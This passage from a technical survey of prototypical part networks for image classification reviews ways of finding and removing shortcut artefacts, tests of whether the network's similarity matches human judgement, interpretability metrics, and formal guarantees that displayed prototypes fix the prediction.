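After the deletion, the network stops recognising marked signs, but refitting it on the same training data increases the weights of the remaining prototypes until it recognises marked signs again. Unmarked signs stay below the rival's score throughout, and a user looking at the two remaining patches would see lettering and a rim.

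*Debugging Concept Bottlenecks through Intervention* makes a similar argument about concept bottleneck models, which first predict human-readable concepts and then compute the class from them. Removing a concept after training is not enough if the part of the network that computes the concepts is incomplete or entangles them.

Deleting prototypes can still work if it removes enough of the readouts. It worked much better in Nauta and colleagues' skin-lesion network, probably because they didn't have to pick out the prototypes by eye.

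### Removing the marked images

Gautam and colleagues concluded that cleaning the data was better than cleaning the network. Their method computes a PRP map for each of the class's ten prototypes on every training image and treats the ten maps as ten views of that image. A clustering algorithm then sorts the images into two groups, ideally one with the artefact and one without. The user discards the group with the artefact and trains a new network on the rest.

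They compared several clustering algorithms with the method of Lapuschkin and colleagues, which uses a single heatmap per image. The table gives the F1 score for finding the marked images in three of these tests, where 1 is perfect:

| Clustering | Square on half | Square on a fifth | Backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| One heatmap per image | 0.45 | 0.04 | 0.91 |
| Ten maps, neural network (SiMVC) | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.60 |
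| Ten maps, weighted spectral clustering | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.98 |

Using ten maps clearly helps when the square is an ordinary artefact. The score of 0.04 means that the single-heatmap method put almost every image into the same group. The choice of algorithm also matters, since another algorithm that used all ten maps reached only 0.61 to 0.76. In a real dataset, users wouldn't know which algorithm had worked unless they looked through the groups themselves.

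The method also assumes that there is one artefact to separate, and it can't help if every image of the class has it. Gautam and colleagues report how well the groups match the planted squares but not the accuracy of a network trained on the cleaned images. Removing the fifth of the images that are marked should leave plenty to train on, but discarding half of a small class could reduce accuracy more than the shortcut did.

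### Penalising what people have marked as wrong

Bontempelli, Giunchiglia and colleagues (2022), in *Concept-level Debugging of Part-Prototype Networks*, keep all the images and change the training instead. Their method, ProtoPDebug, works in rounds:

1. Show people each prototype on the five or ten training images that activate it most.
2. If it seems to respond to an artefact, cut out the region with 95% of its activation and add the embedding of that cut-out to a set of forbidden patches. People can forbid a patch for one class or for all of them.
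3. If the prototype looks good, add its cut-out to a set of patches to remember.
4. Train the network further with two additional loss terms, then start again. Stop when nobody finds an artefact.

The forgetting loss penalises prototypes for matching forbidden patches:

$$\ell_{\text{for}} = \frac{1}{v}\sum_{y=1}^{v}\ \max_{p \in P_y,\ f \in F_y} s(f, p)$$

Here $v$ is the number of classes, $P_y$ contains the prototypes of class $y$, $F_y$ contains its forbidden patches, and $s$ is ProtoPNet's similarity score. The remembering loss instead rewards prototypes for matching the good patches.

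In the bird experiments, the forgetting loss has a weight of 100 and there are five classes, so each point of similarity adds 20 to the total loss. With an $\varepsilon$ of $10^{-8}$, a prototype that coincides with a forbidden patch has a similarity of 18.4 and adds 368. At a squared distance of 1, it adds only 14. The forgetting loss is a strong push compared with the cluster cost, which has a weight of 0.5.

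The maximum covers all the prototypes of a class, including those that nobody marked. If someone forbids the yellow square because of prototype 6, the loss also applies to a lettering prototype that responds to the square. Deleting prototype 6 would not penalise the lettering prototype. However, the loss only discourages matches with the embedding of the cut-out, so a prototype could still pick up the square through a neighbouring cell whose receptive field includes it.

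### How well ProtoPDebug works

Bontempelli and colleagues took five bird species from CUB and added coloured squares to the training photographs of three, using a different colour for each. The test photographs had no squares. An ordinary ProtoPNet learned the squares and did much worse on the test photographs than one trained on clean data. ProtoPDebug did as well as the network trained on clean data after receiving three marked examples, one for each square.

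They compared it with IAIA-BL, an earlier method in which an annotator marks the irrelevant pixels of individual images. Three such masks brought no improvement, and IAIA-BL still did worse than the clean network even with masks for every training photograph. This is probably because a mask applies to only one image, while a forbidden patch applies wherever the square appears. The advantage of forbidding patches is probably greatest for artefacts that always look the same, as these squares do.

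Natural backgrounds are harder. The final version of *Concept-level Debugging of Part-Prototype Networks* includes a test on five other species, chosen because background affected their classification most. In each round, ten people recruited online judged whether the highlighted patches showed the bird or only background. They took six seconds per image on average and agreed 96% of the time. The network initially had prototypes for branches and sky. After the first correction it mostly avoided these, but one species now had a prototype for the sea. After a second correction, people accepted every prototype.

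The average F1 score rose from 0.56 to 0.69, with gains ranging from 0.01 to 0.26. The gains would probably be smaller for species whose backgrounds matter less. The share of the prototypes' strongest activation that lay on the bird rose from 0.68 to 0.90. This share comes from enlarged heatmaps, so it may overstate or understate how much the network still uses the background.

Each round requires little feedback because the networks are small. With five species, two prototypes per species and five images per prototype, each person reviews 50 images per round, which takes about five minutes. At the same pace, a ProtoPNet with 2,000 prototypes would take each person nearly 17 hours per round.

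The last test used chest X-rays labelled for COVID-19, in which text and other traces of how the images were made correlate with the diagnosis. The training set had 7,390 negative and 250 positive images, and the test images came from other collections. Over four rounds, with feedback from the researchers themselves, the F1 score rose from 0.26 to 0.54. This was a large improvement, but the classifier was still poor. If the score is for the positive class, labelling every test image positive would have given 0.51.

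Bontempelli and colleagues made two choices that limit what these results show about the network's features. They froze the pretrained layers of the backbone, so those layers encode the squares as before and only the later parts of the network have changed. They also switched off projection, because it tended to move prototypes back towards the artefacts. Without projection, the patches users see only resemble the network's prototypes.

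The planted-square experiment compares ProtoPDebug with pixel masks, not with deleting prototypes. Bontempelli and colleagues argue that a method that removes prototypes without a forgetting loss is "prone to relapse". The stop-sign refit is good evidence for this, but measuring how much better ProtoPDebug would have done would take a trial on the same network with the same amount of feedback.

Both methods also depend on people recognising the artefact. Elhadri and colleagues note that this is hard when a prototype represents several things at once. In the stop-sign network, none of the heatmaps clearly marked the square, so a user might never have forbidden it.

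### Other ways to retrain or replace the network

Breaking a shortcut's link with the class can also stop it from returning. *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025) describes CBDebug, in which experts remove the concepts they object to. The method then uses their choices to estimate which training images are affected, reweights the images, and retrains the model. For PIP-Net, it also pastes patches of the removed concepts into the training images at random. In the stop-sign data, this would put yellow squares on yield and speed limit signs too, so the square would no longer indicate a stop sign.

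Retraining a flawed network is slow and may not solve the problem. *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks* (2025) instead finds many ProtoPNets that are about equally accurate, so that users can choose one without the flaw. They would still need to test their choice with and without the artefact, because the patches of a flawed network can look fine.

### Tracing an error to a patch in the training images

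A heatmap of a test image can't show an artefact that the image doesn't contain, even if the artefact's absence caused the error. Bacha and George (2025) demonstrate this in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* with a classifier for sheep and cows. They put a red square in the corner of training photographs of sheep, and the classifier then often mistook sheep without the square for cows. For one of these errors, a standard heatmap method, Grad-CAM, mainly highlighted the sheep, which doesn't explain the mistake.

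Their alternative looks for the cause in the training images. It first calculates the gradient of the loss with respect to the model's weights $\theta$, both for the test image and for each training image. This gradient describes how training on the image would change the weights. The method then compares the two gradients by cosine similarity:

$$S = \cos\big(\nabla_\theta L_{\text{train}},\ \nabla_\theta L_{\text{test}}\big)$$

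If $S$ is high, a training step on one image should also reduce the loss on the other. The method then makes a heatmap of the training image that shows how sensitive $S$ is to each pixel. For the misclassified sheep, the most influential training images were sheep with the red square, and the heatmap highlighted the square.

To check such heatmaps, Bacha and George kept only the top-ranked 20% of a training image's pixels, replaced the rest with an average colour, and trained the model for one more step. The loss on the test image fell by 0.078 on average, whereas it rose by 0.083 when they kept a random 20% of the pixels. The maps therefore contain information about what the model learns from an image, though these tests used a small network and small pictures.

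They also varied the share of training photographs of dogs that had a coloured square, from none to all. As the share rose, the network soon began to mistake ships with the square for dogs. Much like the stop-sign network, it still recognised dogs without the square until nearly all the training dogs had one. As the network relied more on the square, more of the heatmaps' most important pixels fell inside it.

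A prototypical part network could in principle offer the same view, because its patches also come from training images. But training feature attribution works for classifiers without prototypes, and it starts from a particular error, so users don't have to look through every prototype. Training feature attribution doesn't remove the shortcuts it finds.

### Finding the features that would correct mistakes

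Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail*, use a separate set of images with ordinary class labels to look for shortcuts in a trained classifier. They cut patches from the images that the classifier assigns to a class and factorise the patches' embeddings into about ten concepts. For each misclassified image, they then nudge the image's embedding in the direction that reduces the error and record which concepts appear or disappear.

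The idea is that a waterbird the classifier misses still looks like a waterbird, so what it lacks is probably the usual water behind it. A landbird mistaken for a waterbird probably has water behind it. The nudge should therefore add the water concept in the first case and remove it in the second. A concept's score is the average of these two effects:

$$S_k = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(E_{\text{missed}} + E_{\text{false alarm}}\big)$$

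Suppose the nudge raises the share of missed waterbirds with an active water concept from 10% to 80%, and lowers the same share among false alarms from 90% to 30%. The score is then (0.7 + 0.6)/2 = 0.65. Vitry and colleagues treat a concept as a shortcut if its score is above 0.55.

They then removed the flagged concepts from the embeddings of test images, without retraining. The test covered birds pasted onto land or water, celebrity photographs in which hair colour goes with gender, and handwritten digits whose colour goes with the digit. The table shows accuracy for the worst-classified group, such as waterbirds on land:

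| Dataset | Original (%) | Flagged concepts removed (%) | Random concepts removed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 45.9 | 63.8 | 43.7 |
| Celebrities | 43.4 | 53.8 | 45.4 |
| Coloured digits | 31.2 | 23.0 | 11.1 |

The result for birds is convincing, and the flagged patches mostly showed vegetation and sea. For celebrities, the comparison is less certain because the random removals varied so much between runs. The flagged patches showed hair, lips and eyebrows, and none of the concepts matched gender closely. For digits, removing the flagged concepts did harm. Vitry and colleagues suggest that colour and shape are entangled in the embeddings, so removing one also removes part of the other.

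They also list results for methods that use labels for the artefact. One of these retrains only the last layer, on data in which background is no longer correlated with class, and reaches 92.9% accuracy on the worst group of birds, though with a larger backbone. The stop-sign refit restored the shortcut because the shortcut still helped predict the class in the data used. A refit on balanced data can instead stop the last layer from using a feature that the backbone still encodes.

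### When every training image has the artefact

The stop-sign network trained with a square on every sign is a hard case for most of these methods. Clustering can't separate marked stop signs from unmarked ones because there are no unmarked ones. Gradient probes need misclassified images, and the network makes no mistakes on stop signs from the same source because they all have the square. Vitry and colleagues recommend using deliberately difficult test images when errors are rare. Training feature attribution could start from a single unmarked sign that the network misclassifies, if someone supplies one.

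ProtoPDebug doesn't need such images because a person provides the missing information, as in its test with coloured squares. But the researchers supplied the marked squares at the start of that test, so it doesn't show whether users would have found them. Photographs of stop signs from another source would be a more dependable check, since the network would fail on nearly all of them.

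## Whether patches the model finds similar look similar to people

Almost every audit described so far depends on a person looking at a patch and recognising what the network responded to. This works only if the network's measure of similarity matches the person's. *This Looks Like That... Does it?* (Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues, 2021) makes this an explicit condition for ProtoPNet: the network must treat two patches as similar exactly when they look similar to a person. Telling someone that one bird's head looks like another's explains something only if they see the likeness in the same features the network used. Otherwise, they would have to work out those features from the embeddings.

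Hoffmann and colleagues tested the condition in both directions on CUB, and it failed both times.

### A head prototype on a bird's stomach

One experiment asked whether patches that the network scores as similar also look similar to people. Hoffmann and colleagues took a test photograph that ProtoPNet classified correctly and one of its strongest prototypes, such as a head that matched the bird's head. They then searched for a small change $\delta$ to the pixels that would move the match to a different place:

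$$\max_{|\delta| \le 8/255}\ \Big(\operatorname*{mean}_{\text{stomach cells}} s(z, p)\; -\; \operatorname*{mean}_{\text{head cells}} s(z, p)\Big)$$

Here $z$ is a patch embedding of the altered photograph and $p$ is the prototype. The limit lets each colour value change by about 3% of its range, which people don't notice.

In their main example, the network matched the head prototype to the stomach after the change, with a higher similarity than it had given the head before. The altered photographs they show all kept their correct species labels, so a user's only warning would be a box in an obviously wrong place.

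They tried this on 200 photographs, using the five strongest prototypes for each. They could move at least one of the five in 99.5% of the photographs with a ResNet-18 backbone and in 93.0% with a ResNet-34. The success rate for any single prototype could be much lower.

This is a worst case, like Sacha and colleagues' attack on the pixels outside the box, and Hoffmann and colleagues themselves don't find the result very surprising. It shows that the embedding of a stomach can lie close to that of a head, but not how often this happens in unaltered photographs.

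### Compression that no patch revealed

In the other experiment, Hoffmann and colleagues tested whether patches that look similar to people also score as similar in the network. They picked 100 of the 200 bird species at random and saved their photographs as heavily compressed JPEG files, at a quality setting of 20%. The compression is hard to see. After training a ProtoPNet on the mixture, they compared each compressed test photograph with its uncompressed original.

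The similarity to the strongest prototype fell sharply in the originals, although the two versions looked the same. The scores didn't all shrink by the same factor. In the photographs examined, the prototypes that matched best before the change generally no longer matched best afterwards.

The table shows the percentage of test photographs classified correctly. The last two rows belong to a remedy in which every training photograph, whatever its species, had a 50% chance of being compressed:

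| Training and test photographs | ResNet-18 | ResNet-34 | VGG-19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No compression | 75.8 | 79.6 | 76.4 |
| 100 species compressed in training and test | 80.2 | 82.1 | 81.1 |
| 100 species compressed in training only | 44.8 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
| Random compression in training, 100 species compressed in test | 74.7 | 76.6 | 74.6 |
| Random compression in training, none in test | 76.3 | 77.7 | 76.3 |

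The third row understates how much accuracy fell on the species whose photographs were no longer compressed. Photographs of the other 100 species are identical in the second and third rows, so the whole drop comes from the affected species. If these make up half of the test photographs, accuracy on them fell by 63 to 72 points. The second row shows why the network learned the shortcut, since compression halves the number of possible species and raised accuracy by 3 to 5 points.

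This experiment matters more than the stomach example for anyone looking for artefacts. The network relied heavily on compression, yet its patches showed heads and wings, so an auditor would have found nothing suspicious in them. More accurate boxes wouldn't have helped, because the traces of compression are inside the correct box along with the head. A PixPNet user would still draw the wrong conclusion, even though the method's guarantee about receptive fields would hold.

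Changing the property in the test photographs reveals the shortcut, but someone has to think of that property first. The set-up is artificial because compression correlated perfectly with species, but weaker correlations like this could plausibly occur in collections that combine photographs from several sources.

### Partial remedies

Random compression during training reduced the accuracy gap between the two kinds of test photographs from more than 30 points to less than 2. Compared with ordinary training and testing, the ResNet-34 lost about 2 points and the other two networks hardly changed. Hoffmann and colleagues describe their remedies as reducing accuracy, but the comparison with the second row is misleading here because that row includes the benefit of the shortcut. The similarity scores also became steadier, though not completely steady.

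The stomach problem was much harder to fix without losing accuracy. Adversarial training, which trains the network on deliberately perturbed photographs, reduced the attack's success rate to 34% for the ResNet-18 and 27% for the ResNet-34. But accuracy on normal photographs fell by around 20 points for each, to 56.3% and 58.8%.

Hoffmann and colleagues present their work as a call for caution and don't dispute that prototypes are generally useful. They tested only ProtoPNet, and only on birds, where people can easily see that a head prototype shouldn't match a stomach. They worry more about medical images, where a user may have no such intuition. They suspect the noise in MRI and ultrasound images could have similar effects, but they didn't test this.

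### Colour, shape or texture

Even a match that looks right can mislead, because a patch has many properties and the network may use only one. *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (Nauta, Jutte and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a white pelican, whose prototype could stand for the white neck, the orange of the beak or the shape of the beak.

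They change one property of the photograph at a time and see how far the similarity falls. They shift the colours to change the hue, blend the photograph with a greyscale copy to reduce saturation, and blend it with uniform grey to reduce contrast. They bend it along a wave to change shapes, and smooth away fine detail with a noise filter to remove texture.

For one photograph, the importance of a property is the drop in similarity, $g - \hat g$, where $g$ is the prototype's similarity to the original and $\hat g$ its similarity to the altered version at the same place. For the prototype in general, they average these drops over all training photographs and weight each one by $g$:

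$$\phi = \frac{\sum_k (g_k - \hat g_k)\, g_k}{\sum_k g_k}$$

The weights prevent photographs without the feature from hiding its importance. Suppose a prototype has similarities of 4, 3 and 0.5 to three photographs, and a change of hue lowers them by 2, 1.5 and 0. The plain average drop is 1.17, but the weighted average is 1.67 because the third photograph, which barely contains the feature, gets little weight.

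The method gave some unexpected results when applied to a ProtoPNet trained on CUB. A patch of red webbed feet represented colour much more than shape, and the photographs of other species that matched it also had red feet. A patch with a conspicuous red eye, however, matched birds with black eyes. Hue mattered little for this prototype, which seemed to respond to dark and light stripes around the eye. Four pelican prototypes look much the same, but shape and contrast mattered most for one, texture for another and hue for the remaining two.

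These scores are more useful for comparing prototypes than for comparing properties. Nauta and colleagues set the strength of each alteration so that all the alterations move the embeddings by the same average distance. This is a reasonable way to make them comparable, but it partly fixes in advance how much hue matters overall relative to contrast. They acknowledge that removing texture may also change shapes slightly. They report no significant difference between scores from training and test photographs, but their p-values are tiny, which would normally indicate a difference.

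The method doesn't need a fixed list of properties. Hoffmann and colleagues' comparison of compressed and uncompressed photographs is essentially the same measurement with compression as a sixth property. A user who tested only the original five could easily have missed the shortcut.

*LucidPPN* (2024) separates colour from shape and texture within the network. One branch processes greyscale images and the other processes only colour, and each has its own prototypes. Users can see whether colour contributed to a match, but they cannot separate the effects of shape and texture, because the greyscale branch processes both.

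### Several patches for one prototype

Users can also work out the relevant property themselves by looking for what several patches share. ProtoPNet isn't designed for this, because projection makes each prototype the embedding of a single patch. Patches with nearby embeddings may look like good illustrations, but they score lower, and the network doesn't compare new photographs with them.

Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *This Looks Like Those*, therefore replace the single point with a ball in the embedding space. ProtoConcepts, as they call the method, gives every patch inside the ball the same similarity score. For a ball with centre $c$ and size $r$, the similarity to a patch embedding $z$ is

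$$s = \min\left(\log\frac{\|z-c\|^2+1}{\|z-c\|^2+\varepsilon},\ \log\frac{r+1}{r+\varepsilon}\right)$$

If $r$ is 0.1 and $\varepsilon$ is 0.0001, for example, the score can't exceed 2.40. Patches at squared distances of 0.01 and 0.05 would score 4.61 and 3.04 in ProtoPNet, but here they both score 2.40. All training patches in the ball are then equally good examples, so the network can show several of them and skip projection.

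One extra loss term pulls several prototypes of the correct class towards each training photograph so that the balls contain patches, and a second keeps the balls small. After training, the method deletes any prototype whose ball is empty.

The starting size of the balls matters a lot. In a version of ProtoPool with 202 prototypes, a starting value of 4.0 left only 61 prototypes with any patches to show and an accuracy of 81.5%. A value of 4.5 left 188 and an accuracy of 85.2%, about the same as the original ProtoPool. But balls that are too large mix patches that have little in common.

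The male ruby-throated hummingbird is an example of how ProtoConcepts can help users. The patches it displays include both red and grey throats, and what they share seems to be the grey head and the way it meets the pale breast. ProtoPNet displays a patch with a red throat, so a birdwatcher would naturally assume that the red matters. In a small study, people who had to pick the network's prediction from two explanations were right 62.1% of the time with ProtoConcepts and 51.5% with ProtoPNet. Guessing would give 50%.

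Viewing several patches for a prototype can also reveal that it stands for two unrelated things. *PIP-Net* (Nauta, Schlötterer and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with cartoon pictures of two children who are happy if there is a sun or a dog. ProtoPNet's training pulls patches from the same class together, so one prototype could represent both the sun and the dog. If projection then set that prototype to a patch of the sun, the user would not learn that it also represents the dog.

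Users still have to guess what the patches share, as Ma and colleagues acknowledge, and some visual features have no name. Showing more patches would not have exposed the compression either, because all the patches in a ball could come from compressed photographs and still look like ordinary heads to a user.

### Scoring prototypes against body parts

Looking at examples is impractical for 2,000 prototypes, and researchers can choose flattering examples. *Evaluation and Improvement of Interpretability for Self-Explainable Part-Prototype Networks* (Huang, Xue and colleagues, 2022) uses the 15 body parts marked in CUB to score prototypes automatically. The method draws a 72-by-72-pixel box around the peak of a prototype's enlarged similarity map and records which parts lie inside.

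The consistency score is the percentage of prototypes that keep finding the same part. Let $a_i$ be the share of a species' test photographs in which part $i$ is inside the prototype's box. The prototype is consistent if

$$\max_i a_i \ge 0.8$$

With 30 test photographs, a prototype whose box contains the eye in 25 of them passes, and one whose box contains it in 23 fails. The stability score is the percentage of cases in which the box contains exactly the same parts before and after adding random noise to the photograph. With a ResNet-34 backbone, the results were:

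| Network | Consistency (%) | Stability (%) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoTree | 10.0 | 21.6 | 70.1 |
| ProtoPNet | 15.1 | 53.8 | 79.2 |
| ProtoPool | 32.4 | 57.6 | 80.3 |
| TesNet | 53.3 | 65.4 | 82.8 |
| Huang and colleagues | 70.6 | 72.1 | 84.0 |

ProtoPNet's consistency ranged from 15.1% to 31.6% across five backbones. Huang and colleagues conclude that most of its prototypes are not interpretable, because they don't represent the same part in different photographs.

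Their own network starts from a revised ProtoPNet that measures similarity with a product, as TesNet does, and pushes each species' prototypes away from one another. These revisions and some changed training settings raised consistency from 15.1% to 52.9%. Calculating each species' score from only its own prototypes raised it to 67.5%. With this change, a prototype for a chipping sparrow's wing is under less pressure to ignore the nearly identical wing of a field sparrow, and the average prototype had 8.5 close neighbours among other species' prototypes, up from 3.9. Adding a loss term that keeps the layout of the deep feature grid similar to that of an earlier layer raised consistency to 70.6%.

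Accuracy rises with both scores in the table, and Huang and colleagues found that species with more consistent prototypes were easier to classify. But accuracy is not a reliable guide to the scores. ProtoTree, with a backbone pretrained on nature photographs, reached 82.2% accuracy with a consistency of only 16.4%.

A low consistency score doesn't always mean a bad prototype. Female hummingbirds lack the male's red throat, so a prototype that detected it perfectly could still fail. A prototype that detected legs could also fail if they were hidden in more than a fifth of the photographs. The box is also drawn by enlarging a map, the method that did worst in Xu-Darme and colleagues' tests. ProtoTree's map was especially poor, so some of its inconsistency may come from how the box is drawn and not from the network.

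High scores can also mislead. The box covers a tenth of the photograph, enough for an eye, a beak and a throat at once, and the consistency score doesn't show whether the network uses their colour or their shape. Prototypes in the compression experiment could have matched heads in every photograph and still passed the consistency test. A prototype can also score as perfectly stable without matching any part of the body. If it matches a signature in the corner and stays there when noise is added, it counts as stable because the box contains no body parts before or after the noise.

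The scores also don't measure how much a prototype contributes to the classification. With four backbones, the post-hoc prototypes of Tan and colleagues scored 11 to 24 points higher on stability than earlier prototype networks, but most of a ResNet-34's accuracy on ImageNet came from the remainder that users can't see separately.

Part purity, which Nauta and colleagues introduced with PIP-Net, is a stricter measure of location. It is unrelated to the purity of a patch's neighbours and to EPIC's purity of channels. For each prototype, they take the ten photographs with the strongest matches, cut a 32-by-32-pixel patch from each, and calculate how often the centre of the same body part lies inside the patch. *Supplementary material for PIP-Net* (2023) adds that the measure does not distinguish left from right eyes, wings or legs.

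| Network | Part purity on training photographs |
|---|---|
| ProtoTree | 0.13 |
| ProtoPool | 0.35 |
| ProtoPShare | 0.43 |
| ProtoPNet | 0.44 |
| PIP-Net, ResNet-50 | 0.63 |
| PIP-Net, ConvNeXt | 0.92 |

The earlier networks in this table all use ResNet backbones, so 0.63 is the fairer figure to compare them with. Even this comparison may favour PIP-Net, since its finer grid can place a small patch more precisely. Nauta and colleagues attribute the improvement to training on copies of each photograph, altered in ways chosen so that people would still consider them similar. But this only teaches the network to ignore the changes used in training, which include brightness and sharpness but not compression.

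ProtoPool is more consistent than ProtoPNet but less pure, so the two measures are not interchangeable. Purity covers only a prototype's ten strongest matches, which could all show an eye while weaker ones show twigs. It is also low for some prototypes that people would understand at once. For example, some PIP-Net prototypes respond to anything bright blue or to tree leaves, and they score low because they don't correspond to a single body part.

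The ranking of recent networks still depends on the measure. The parts found by *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026) are the most consistent and stable in its comparison, but those found by another method, PDiscoFormer, match the marked body parts slightly better. All of these scores can only be computed on datasets with such marks, which most datasets don't have.

### Recognising birds by car parts

In ProtoPNet, projection is supposed to connect each prototype to something a person can look at. Baniecki and Biecek tested how much this connection means by giving a bird classifier prototypes from photographs of cars. They used ProtoViT, the transformer network whose prototypes are small groups of patches. After training it on CUB, they replaced each prototype with the most similar group of patches from Stanford Cars and trained the network further. They also tried a simpler version that just used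 car photographs for projection during normal training. The table shows the percentage of bird photographs classified correctly:

| Backbone | Bird patches | Car patches, projection only | Car patches, substituted and retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-Tiny | 84.5 | 68.6 | 77.8 |
| DeiT-Small | 86.1 | 77.1 | 83.6 |
| CaiT-XXS-24 | 87.2 | 74.5 | 85.7 |

The best of these networks classified almost 86% of the birds correctly by comparing them with cars. Accuracy was no higher, at 85.6% with the same backbone, when the patches came from 13 bird species that don't appear in CUB.

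As projection guarantees, each prototype in this network is still exactly the embedding of known patches, and the class scores come from similarities to those patches. Yet in one example, the strongest reason for recognising a least auklet is that its eye resembles a headlight, with a similarity of 3.23 out of a possible 4. Projection always finds the nearest patches in whatever photographs it searches, but it can't guarantee that the property a person notices in them is the one the embedding describes. The mismatch is just harder to spot with bird photographs, because a patch of a wing looks like a sensible reason for naming a bird.

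Some of the car patches make sense, such as orange paint matched with orange feathers and a black door matched with a black wing. If a prototype represents only a colour, a car can illustrate it as well as a bird can, and perhaps better, because people won't think the prototype represents a wing. Baniecki and Biecek warn against reading too much into such resemblances, because people easily find them once they expect them.

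In fairness to normally trained networks, nobody would end up with this one by accident. Baniecki and Biecek had full access to the model, chose the cars deliberately and retrained the network to recover its accuracy. With projection alone, using the cars lowered accuracy by 9 to 16 points, so bird patches evidently fit the prototypes of a normally trained network better than car patches do. Part of that drop may come from the set-up, though, because the simpler version assigned the car photographs to bird species at random, which left only a small selection for each prototype. And even 68.6% accuracy is far above the 0.5% that guessing among 200 species would give.

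The high accuracy after retraining isn't very surprising. If the backbone's embeddings are good, the last layer can probably separate the species using about 2,000 similarity scores to almost any varied set of reference points. ProtoPShare's accuracy also stayed high when its designers merged prototypes at random. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that accuracy doesn't validate the patches, but weaker evidence that the patches in an ordinary ProtoViT are wrong.

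PIP-Net has no projection step, so nobody can swap its prototypes this way. But Baniecki and Biecek found that someone who controls the training of a prototype network can make it respond to a hidden trigger that doesn't appear in its explanations.

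## Whether the patches shown are enough to fix the prediction

A user who interprets every displayed patch correctly may still not know why the network chose its answer. A ProtoPNet trained on CUB computes its class scores from 2,000 activations, but the user typically sees ten or fewer, and the others could have favoured a different species. *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks* (Soria, Chihani and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the displayed matches guarantee the prediction and found that they usually don't.

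### Two penguins with the same best match

They illustrate the problem with an imaginary network that tells emperor penguins from royal penguins using five prototypes. The names in the table are only for the reader's benefit, since the network has nothing but vectors. The two columns of weights make up its weight matrix:

| Prototype | Weight for emperor | Weight for royal | Activation, bird A | Activation, bird B |
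|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emperor's beak | 10 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| Emperor's yellow neck patch | 10 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Black back, white belly | 7 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Royal's beak | 0 | 10 | 8 | 8 |
| Royal's yellow crest | 0 | 15 | 2 | 2 |

Multiplying the activations by the weights gives the class scores:

| Bird | Emperor | Royal |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 + 30 + 7 = 47 | 5 + 80 + 30 = 115 |
| B | 60 + 70 + 7 = 137 | 5 + 80 + 30 = 115 |

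The network classifies bird A as a royal penguin and bird B as an emperor. The strongest match for both birds is the royal penguin's beak, with an activation of 8, so a user who sees only that match gets the same explanation for two different predictions. The user can also infer that no other prototype scored above 8, but this is true of both birds.

### What a guarantee requires

An abductive latent explanation is a set of reported similarities that guarantees the class for every image sharing them. If $v$ is the photograph to explain and $c$ its predicted class, the set $\mathcal{E}$ has to satisfy

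$$\text{for every image } x:\quad \phi_{\mathcal{E}}(f(x), f(v)) \;\Rightarrow\; \kappa(x) = c$$

Here $f$ is the backbone, $\kappa(x)$ is the class the network predicts for $x$, and $\phi_{\mathcal{E}}$ is the condition that $x$ agrees with $v$ on everything reported. Earlier formal explanations were sets of pixels with this property, which take very long to compute and are hard to read.

The simplest way to build such a set is to report prototypes in order of activation, highest first. Every unreported activation must lie between zero and the lowest reported one. Soria and colleagues test the set by giving each unreported prototype whichever of these two extremes most helps a rival class. If the predicted class still beats every rival, the set is sufficient. Otherwise, they report the next prototype and test again.

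For bird A, this takes two steps:

| Reported activations | Range for the others | Emperor, worst case | Royal, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Royal's beak, 8 | 0 to 8 | 216 | 120 |
| Royal's beak, 8, and emperor's neck patch, 3 | 0 to 3 | 81 | 95 |

Two prototypes are therefore enough to guarantee "royal", even though the second is evidence for "emperor". The second helps because it is the next strongest match and scores only 3, so the emperor's beak can't score more than 3.

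Many displays would leave out the neck patch because they show only evidence for the predicted class. According to *Personalized Interpretability*, PIP-Net, for example, shows the prototypes whose weight for that class exceeds a threshold. A user can't conclude from such a display that the model must predict that class without also knowing how strongly the prototypes for rival classes matched.

### Bounds from the distances between prototypes

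Ranking by activation ignores the positions of the prototypes in the embedding space. A patch that is very close to one prototype can't also be close to another that is far from the first. The triangle inequality makes this precise. For a patch embedding $z$, a reported prototype $p_j$ and an unreported prototype $p_i$,

$$|d(z,p_j) - d(p_j,p_i)| \;\le\; d(z,p_i) \;\le\; d(z,p_j) + d(p_j,p_i)$$

The distances between prototypes are known once the network has been trained. Suppose two prototypes are 1 apart. With ProtoPNet's similarity formula and $\varepsilon = 0.0001$, the reported distance to one of them limits the similarity to the other as follows:

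| Reported distance | Possible distance to the other prototype | Possible similarity to it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.8 to 1.2 | 0.53 to 0.94 |
| 1.0 | 0 to 2 | 0.22 to 9.21 |

The close match almost determines the second similarity, while the distant one barely constrains it. In general, the range of possible distances is twice as wide as the smaller of the two known distances.

Soria and colleagues use a second bound that combines several reported distances for the same patch. Each distance places the patch on a sphere around a prototype, so two distances place it where the spheres intersect. They enclose this intersection in the smallest possible ball. For example, a patch at distances of 0.6 and 0.8 from two prototypes that are 1 apart must lie in a ball of radius 0.48. Each additional distance can shrink the ball but never enlarge it.

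Both methods report pairs of a patch and a prototype. They need at least one pair for every cell of the grid, because an activation is a maximum over all cells and an unreported cell could match any prototype. The algorithm adds pairs until no other class can be predicted, then removes every pair not needed for the guarantee.

### How many prototypes it takes

In *Beyond L2*, Soria and colleagues extended the method to networks that don't use Euclidean distance. Reporting prototypes in order of activation gave these results on CUB (the figure after ± is the spread between photographs):

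| Network | Prototypes needed | Share of all prototypes (%) | Seconds per photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 314 ± 218 | 16 | 1.0 |
| ProtoPool | 67 ± 44 | 30.5 | 0.2 |
| PIP-Net | 18 ± 38 | 2.3 | 1.0 |
| TesNet | 58 ± 156 | 2.9 | 2.1 |
| ProtoPNet with Gaussian prototypes | 95 ± 211 | 4.7 | 0.3 |

For the last three networks, the spread is at least about twice the average, so most photographs probably need fewer prototypes than the average and a few need many more. ProtoPool needs far fewer prototypes than ProtoPNet, but they make up a larger share of ProtoPool's small pool.

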